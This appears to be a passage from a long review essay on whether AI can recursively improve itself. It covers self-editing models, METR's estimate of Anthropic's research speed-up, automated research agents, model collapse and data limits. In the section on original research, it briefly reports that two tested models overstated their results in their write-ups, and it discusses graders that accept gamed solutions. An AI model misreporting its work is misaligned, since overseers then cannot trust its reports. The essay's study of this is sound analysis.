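One result bears on whether better models are better improvers. Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The smallest made no edit. The other two broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and one of them submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-weight model compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers and used the difference to choose what to change. It could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers filled part of the copy's weights with noise, which left it unable to solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty part and raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged copy.

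So larger models were better at improving a model, as premise 4 requires, though people had made the larger models by ordinary training. Even the largest model was bad at predicting what its edits would do. In the session described most fully, most of the edits it tried made it worse, and it found a good one only by testing. With a reliable world model of its own workings, it could predict the effect of an edit and would need far fewer tests, but nothing in the experiment suggests that Qwen has one.

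### Why lines of code are a poor measure of research

AI laboratories can change the model, the harness, the training data and the training method all at once. Their self-improvement loop also includes thousands of people, which makes it harder to tell how much of the progress comes from AI.

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Research may not have sped up as much. For example, a researcher who used to write 100 lines of code for an experiment might now produce 800 for the same experiment, because AI makes it easy to add extra tests, charts and tools.

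Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 repairs that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The repairs were useful, but they didn't necessarily save four years of research, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. Faster coding also creates delays elsewhere, and people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code Claude writes. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

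People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work than when asked about their speed or output. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much AI increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. In a broader survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic acknowledges that people may overestimate such effects.

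Thomas Kwa of METR used the amount of code to estimate the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled this output if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is hard to check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

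A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. The most thorough outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

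METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

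METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, which makes it less likely that Anthropic simply did more of the same work on more chips.

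Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily settle the matter.

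The redactions matter partly because Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In an unpublished version that METR read, Anthropic put the speed-up at just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

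### How much AI help does a doubling require?

If AI really has doubled the speed of progress, it must have much more than doubled the researchers' effective labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies find better algorithms and because they use more computing power. Suppose that each normally supplies half of the progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must then improve three times as fast, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers and chips for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to

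√(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling this progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Under slightly different assumptions, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten. Anthropic employees informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models, which is surprisingly close to that guess.

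By the same arithmetic, if AI had only doubled the researchers' labour, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and total progress would rise by about 20%. The fourfold gain that employees reported in March would raise total progress by half. METR's central estimate could be mostly due to AI only if Anthropic's employees were right about a gain of roughly tenfold. If their gain is closer to twofold, either the doubling has other causes or the economic model is wrong.

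Cotra regards the doubling as a sign that progress could soon speed up much further, since better AI would in turn multiply the researchers' labour. But by the same calculation, Anthropic needed perhaps ten times as much labour to make progress twice as fast, and it will need still more to maintain that pace because ideas keep getting harder to find. AI could therefore get steadily more helpful without progress accelerating any further.

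### Can AI agents do original research?

AI can add more labour to research as it becomes able to take over more of the process. Anthropic tests every Claude model it releases by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, but the improvement between models is large.

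Original research also requires inventing new methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

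Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers the human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Yet AI agents have also outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

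Two differences between the Epoch and Anthropic experiments help reconcile these results. Both had measurable goals, but Anthropic's agents had to reduce faults that people had already identified, while Epoch's models had to discover a new training method. The experiments also used different standards of comparison. Epoch's was a human method already known to work, and most human ideas never get that far. An AI could therefore fall well short of a successful discovery and still do better than experts' typical suggestions.

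In an earlier Anthropic project, in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, but they worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week. Some of their advantage may have come from making more attempts. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

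AI is getting better at judging what to try next in research, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Of Anthropic's figures, these come closest to measuring a world model of research, because they test whether the model can predict which step will help. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of its overall speed-up comes from better prediction or better memory.

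### Have later rounds brought larger gains?

No published study has yet shown several rounds of improvement in which each round makes the next faster. In such a process, equal gains would come at ever shorter intervals, or each round would bring a larger gain than the last.

In the one ELITE run for which Ren and colleagues report scores after every round, the first successful update raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more successful updates added only five points in total, and performance fell twice along the way. The starting agent seems to have been easy to improve, since six of the seven changes ELITE tried in the first successful round each raised the score to between 77% and 83% on their own.

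The researchers also ran ELITE on a better starting agent with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. This agent solved 43 of the 60 tasks at the start, 44 after the first successful update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth. Progress was fastest between the first and third updates, but the differences are only a few tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether progress was accelerating.

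AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the intervals between them showed no sign of getting shorter. But the same human-built agent wrote all the changes in this run, so the system could not get better at writing them. Only the ignition test used an improved agent to write the changes, and it stopped after one such replacement.

Anthropic's loop is the only one that has clearly sped up. METR's public estimate of that speedup compares the period before October 2025 with the year after it, so it can't show whether progress is still getting faster or has settled at a higher speed. Determining this would require a separate estimate for each new generation of models, along with AI's share of the work in each. Some of that information may be in the redacted evidence. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over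 the next year.

Anthropic may have kept making gains where the smaller systems levelled off because it also trains new models. ELITE and AIDE² kept the same model throughout, and Ord expects improvements to a harness to run out quickly unless the model changes too. A new model can make better use of the old harness and find changes that its predecessor missed. But training one takes months and many chips, so researchers outside the large companies can't easily repeat the experiment.

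## Objections about feedback, data and the physical world

Anthropic's loop has sped up, but premise 6 requires that no outside limit stops such a loop before it produces general intelligence. A chip shortage could stop it. Sceptics have also argued that a self-improving system would run out of new information, lack practice at most kinds of work, or have to wait for physical experiments. Others expect AI development to become so complicated that most of the gains are lost.

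### What a model can learn from its own output

A company could have a model write a million articles and then train the next model on them. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* why this alone would not make the new model better.

Suppose that when people ask the old model what year a bridge opened, it answers "1932" 70% of the time and "1933" 30% of the time. The right answer is 1933. Let Q be the old model's distribution of answers and R the new model's. If the new model trains on the old one's answers, its average loss, the penalty for bad predictions, is

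H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's answers are, and the new model can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's answers differ from the old one's, and it is zero only when the two match. The new model therefore does best by also answering "1932" 70% of the time, regardless of the facts about the bridge.

The new model also learns from a limited number of samples, which makes things worse. Suppose each generation sees ten answers from the one before and copies their proportions. Eight of the ten might happen to be 1932, and the next generation would then give that answer 80% of the time. Zenil and colleagues use a measure of diversity equivalent to the chance that two random answers differ. With N samples, each generation multiplies this measure by 1 − 1/N on average. When N is ten, about 12% of the original diversity is left after 20 generations. Eventually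 one answer disappears for good, and in this example there is a 70% chance that it is the right one. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

In practice, companies keep their old data and add new data, which can prevent collapse. Zenil and colleagues also reject the stronger claim that every generation needs some minimum share of outside information. The share can keep shrinking, as long as the sum of the shares over all generations grows without limit. For example, if correct outside data make up half of what the first new generation learns from, a third for the second, a quarter for the third and so on, the original error shrinks toward zero, with a tenth of it left after nine generations. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size.

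The correction can come from sources other than text that people wrote. A program could look up the bridge in a register and delete every wrong answer, and a model trained on the remaining answers would always give 1933, even though the old model had written all of them. Chess programs improve by playing against themselves because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a clock can show whether a rewritten program runs faster. Zenil and colleagues consider a loop closed in the harmful sense when one family of models supplies the proposals, the target and the judgement, so a loop without people may still be open.

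A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing a set of data can't add to the information those data contain about an unknown fact. If nothing in an AI's data bears on whether a new compound is poisonous, thinking for longer won't settle the question. But computation can bring out what the data already imply. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, though finding them can still take an enormous amount of work.

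AI research is mostly of this second sort. A laboratory with enough chips can calculate whether a new training method reduces a model's errors on a given body of text. The formal argument therefore rules out improvement by pure imitation, which no leading company relies on, but it is much weaker against a loop that tests its proposals. The dispute is about how good those tests are.

### How much of AI research can a program check?

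In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel thought the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because he thinks AI research is easy to check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that these systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody knows why it works.

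Cindy Wu wrote on X that defining a metric that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers her by suggesting some measures of general progress. These include a model's prediction errors on text that its developers kept out of training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system that knows only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

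Some existing checks are poor. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that when automatic graders accept solutions to SWE-bench's programming problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI similarly argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that prediction errors will keep falling as models grow, but that nobody knows whether the resulting models will be more valuable to users.

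Weak tests do more harm when agents can propose many changes quickly. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes to a training method, of which 100 are real improvements. A test that accepts all 100 but also accepts 5% of the others lets through 495 bad changes, so only about one accepted change in six is an improvement. A second test with the same error rate would raise this to four in five, as long as its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Using the model that proposed the changes as the second test would probably help less. Even the first test alone is useful, though, because it leaves the laboratory with 595 changes to examine closely instead of 10,000.

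The difficulty is greatest when the system has to decide what to test. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) explains that human researchers rejected the agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues because the agents kept going with approaches that had plainly failed and were bad at deciding what evidence would answer the question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

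Patel could reply that one success in a hundred attempts is enough if a program can recognise it. That is true of a faster training program, but less true of a new way to measure general ability, because checking the measure means comparing its results with how well AI does real work.

### Can AI become skilled without practice?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Tom Reed's "Goodhart singularity" is an intelligence explosion in which AI inside a data centre keeps getting better at tests without getting better at much else. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly lead to an AI able to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

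Reed starts from the observation that AI systems get good at what they get to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI models, says that one engineer spends a week on each exercise, which addresses one observed failure. Reed thinks nobody would need to work through failures like this if models generalised well. Patel made much the same point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that laboratories were paying for exercises in using web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if they were close to building something that learns as people do.

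Most jobs also leave few records that a model could practise on. The internet contains an enormous amount of finished coding work, because a program is itself text, but for negotiation or management it contains mostly advice and commentary. Reed compares training on this to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve this, because it still couldn't learn from data that don't exist.

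Reed also does not think simulation could fill the gap, because some facts don't exist until people make choices. A company that wants to know whether anyone will pay for a refrigerator that orders its own milk has to put one on sale, since customers may not know themselves. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his moves alone, and the other players make the plan useless within about five minutes.

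If Reed is right, general ability would come from putting AI to work in thousands of businesses, a slow, expensive and public process. Patel once expected something similar but faster. In an earlier essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that solving continual learning could lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", with AIs across the economy learning on the job. If copies of one model could pool their lessons, a single system might learn thousands of occupations at once. The returns would probably diminish, though. According to a passage quoted on the same site, the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less.

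Patel and Reed both treat deployment as a source of ability, but they differ on what has to come first. In Patel's account, the explosion begins after someone has solved continual learning. Reed doubts that AI researchers shut in a data centre could solve it, because they would have no real problems to test their solutions on.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answers the practice objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that trained networks generalise badly, but thinks that learning algorithms generalise well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master both games by playing against itself. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people can also use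 it to understand string theory.

AI in a data centre would therefore only have to invent an algorithm that can learn nursing from about as much experience as a person needs, without learning nursing itself. Companies could then collect that experience fairly quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

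Davidson also answers Reed's question about testing. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, then see how quickly it learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or an awkward government computer system. An algorithm that learns those quickly would probably learn hospital work quickly too. Davidson admits that companies may refuse to share their data. He suggests contracts under which an AI trained on one company's records works only for that company, although AI would then learn more slowly than if companies pooled their records.

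The examples support only half of this argument. AlphaZero played millions of matches to learn each new game, and transformers need huge amounts of data in every field where people use them. They show that an algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can learn from little experience in all of them. Humans show that one system can do both, but not how to build a machine that does.

The head cameras would not completely satisfy Reed either. The recordings show what people did, but not what would have happened if someone had made a different offer in a negotiation, so an AI would have to try other offers itself. Still, a new employee learns a great deal by watching others first, so the recordings would shorten the period of practice.

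Patel now holds a view close to Davidson's. He points out that GPT-6 is narrow too, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos, yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. But that progress also came from far more chips and years of human demonstrations and feedback, so automated research would have to find substitutes for them.

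### Does the reply assume that the memory gap is closed?

An algorithm that learns a job from a few months of experience is most of what other researchers call continual learning. Davidson lists four ways to get one. Developers could make training more efficient, improve learning within the context window (perhaps by letting the model store internal "thoughts" there instead of words), have AI turn a little real experience into a lot of synthetic practice, or find an entirely new approach. The first two would close the memory gap directly.

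So Davidson's answer to Reed still requires closing the gap, but not before the loop begins. In his account, the software intelligence explosion starts roughly when a company's AIs working alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. He expects AI at that point still to need much more data than people do to learn a new skill, and to make up for it with speed and numbers. This isn't circular, because an AI that needs a lot of data to learn can design one that needs less if experiments show which designs learn from the least data.

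However, past progress only weakly supports this prediction. Davidson himself is unsure how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. Reed attributes most of the improvement to better data. Patel's own study of models and datasets from 2019 to 2026 also found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than network design did.

That study makes Patel hopeful because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, improvements that AI researchers can make without expertise in other fields. An automated researcher could presumably make them too. But filtering the internet more carefully won't turn up a record of work that nobody wrote down. Reed's objection therefore stands unless the loop produces a new way to learn, and the two models that Epoch AI tested in October 2026 fell far short of people at inventing a training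 method.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson argues that the memory gap would also slow the loop. Today's models are competent with the transformer because their training data includes millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. When AI invents a successor, no such training data will exist for the new design. AI could write up the discovery, but a few papers would not be enough for a system that needs many varied examples. Human researchers who read those papers might soon understand the new design better than the AI that invented it. Forethought calls this loss of competence a "paradigm tax".

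A laboratory short of training examples could have AI generate a large and varied set, or make its models learn from fewer examples. Either would take time and chips that could have gone into further research.

A second slowdown would come when AI surpasses the human experts it learns from. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, but no expert can demonstrate work that is better than the best experts' work. AI would have to produce that training data itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Reinforcement learning already does some of this, but Davidson expects it to be harder than learning from people.

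He would be surprised if these two effects more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. He also thinks the explosion would still accelerate, because the effects would make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each step would otherwise take 90% as long as the one before, it would still take about 90% as long with these effects included.

| Step | Months without a data problem | If data problems add 50% to every step | If they add 50%, 80%, 116% and 159% in turn |
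|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 18.9 |

A constant burden delays every step, but the steps still get shorter. If the burden grows, progress can slow down instead of accelerating. In this example, a rise from 50% to 67% between the first two steps would be enough to stop the acceleration, because the steps were shortening only slowly. Such slow shortening may be realistic, since Tadepalli's main estimate of the returns to efficiency is barely above the threshold for acceleration.

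Davidson reasonably expects the tax to disappear once AI can learn new ideas as easily as people do. Until then the tax might grow, because each invention would build on others that no human has written about. His conclusion therefore depends on the loop closing the memory gap fairly early, and it is much less secure if continual learning is one of the last things AI discovers.

### Waiting for physical experiments

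Hassabis's doubts about closing the loop concerned robots and the natural sciences, which depend on physical trials. AI itself also runs on physical equipment. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, points out that a system that could design its own successors would still need data centres, and that fully self-sufficient AI depends on humanoid robots.

Faster thinking speeds up experiments only up to a point. Suppose a chemist needs ten rounds to develop a paint for ships, and each round takes two weeks of planning and analysis and two weeks in the laboratory. The project takes 40 weeks. AI that plans and analyzes instantly cuts it to 20. AI that also chooses better experiments, and needs only four rounds, cuts it to eight. With robots, it could test a hundred paints in each round. But if the customer wants proof that the paint lasts five years at sea, the proof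 takes five years, unless someone has a quick test that predicts the result. To show that a quick test is reliable, someone has to compare its predictions with how paint has held up after years at sea.

Medicine has the same problem with drug trials, which take years partly because of safety and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who stop at that observation and people who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacle. They ask whether institutions could test drugs faster, for instance by doing part of the work in computer simulations.

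None of this would necessarily stop AI from improving AI. A training run takes time and electricity, but it happens on machines the laboratory already owns, so AI could become superhuman at AI research without running physical experiments. Better chips would strengthen this feedback loop, but the factories that make them take years to build.

Physical limits matter more for what the loop could produce. An AI could match a typical human chemist without making new discoveries, because it can read what chemists already know. To gain physical skill, however, a robot needs practice with real objects, since learned simulators reproduce their own mistakes. Slow experiments are therefore a weak objection to AGI defined as typical human ability at mental work, a stronger one to AGI that includes physical skill, and strongest against the claim that superintelligence would transform the natural sciences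 within a year or two.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert expects losses throughout the self-improvement loop rather than a single obstacle that stops it. In his Interconnects essay, he uses "lossy self-improvement" to describe a process in which AI becomes central to AI development, but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, while building a leading model means improving many things at once without making any of them worse. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, there was excitement about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs, but it never changed how he worked.

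Another objection is that extra agents add less and less. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and somebody has to give them useful things to do. Lambert thinks some researchers could direct 30 or 40 agents a day but few could think of 300 tasks. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design for how much faster a job runs when many processors share it. If a tenth of the work can't be shared, ten agents make the job 5.3 times as fast and 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number can make it more than ten times as fast.

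Lambert's third friction is organisational. People decide which projects get chips worth billions of dollars, and they argue about it. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, but it makes him doubt that a company would ever hand its research over to AI completely.

All three stem from the complexity brake, a term Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen used for the way each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The economic models already include this effect as the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Coordinating agents is a less familiar problem, and it has turned out to be partly solvable. By September 2026, laboratories were running thousands of agents at once, fairly productively, according to Lambert's *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). Agents can now assign work to other agents, so the number of tasks one person can think of matters less than it did.

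*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, which also counts against Lambert. But the same account describes a lot of loss. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers needed roughly ten times as much effective labour to make progress twice as fast. Progress can still accelerate when most of the extra effort is wasted, as long as AI labour grows quickly enough to compensate.

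Lambert also thinks automated research will be extremely good at improving existing methods but may not produce the new kinds of idea that continual learning or world models would require. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), published in October 2026, he still held that AI would become superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, premise 4 could be largely true even though people still had to supply the breakthroughs, including Davidson's sample-efficient algorithm.

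The organisational limits that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise mostly apply after AI has become capable. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon those abilities transform society. A hospital may take years to reorganise around an AI that could already do much of its work. This delays AI's effects without slowing recursive self-improvement, unless Reed is right that AI needs to work in the hospital to become good at the job.

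### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers cited computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from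 bad ones.

People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. This is close to the disagreement over whether the self-improvement loop or the breakthroughs must come first.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. One researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Firm believers also tend to leave universities for the laboratories, which would produce a split even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

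The numbers don't show how common these opinions are among AI researchers, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and they found ten of those through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so they can't show whether it has changed the academics' minds. Patel cites that acceleration as part of the evidence for changing his own mind.
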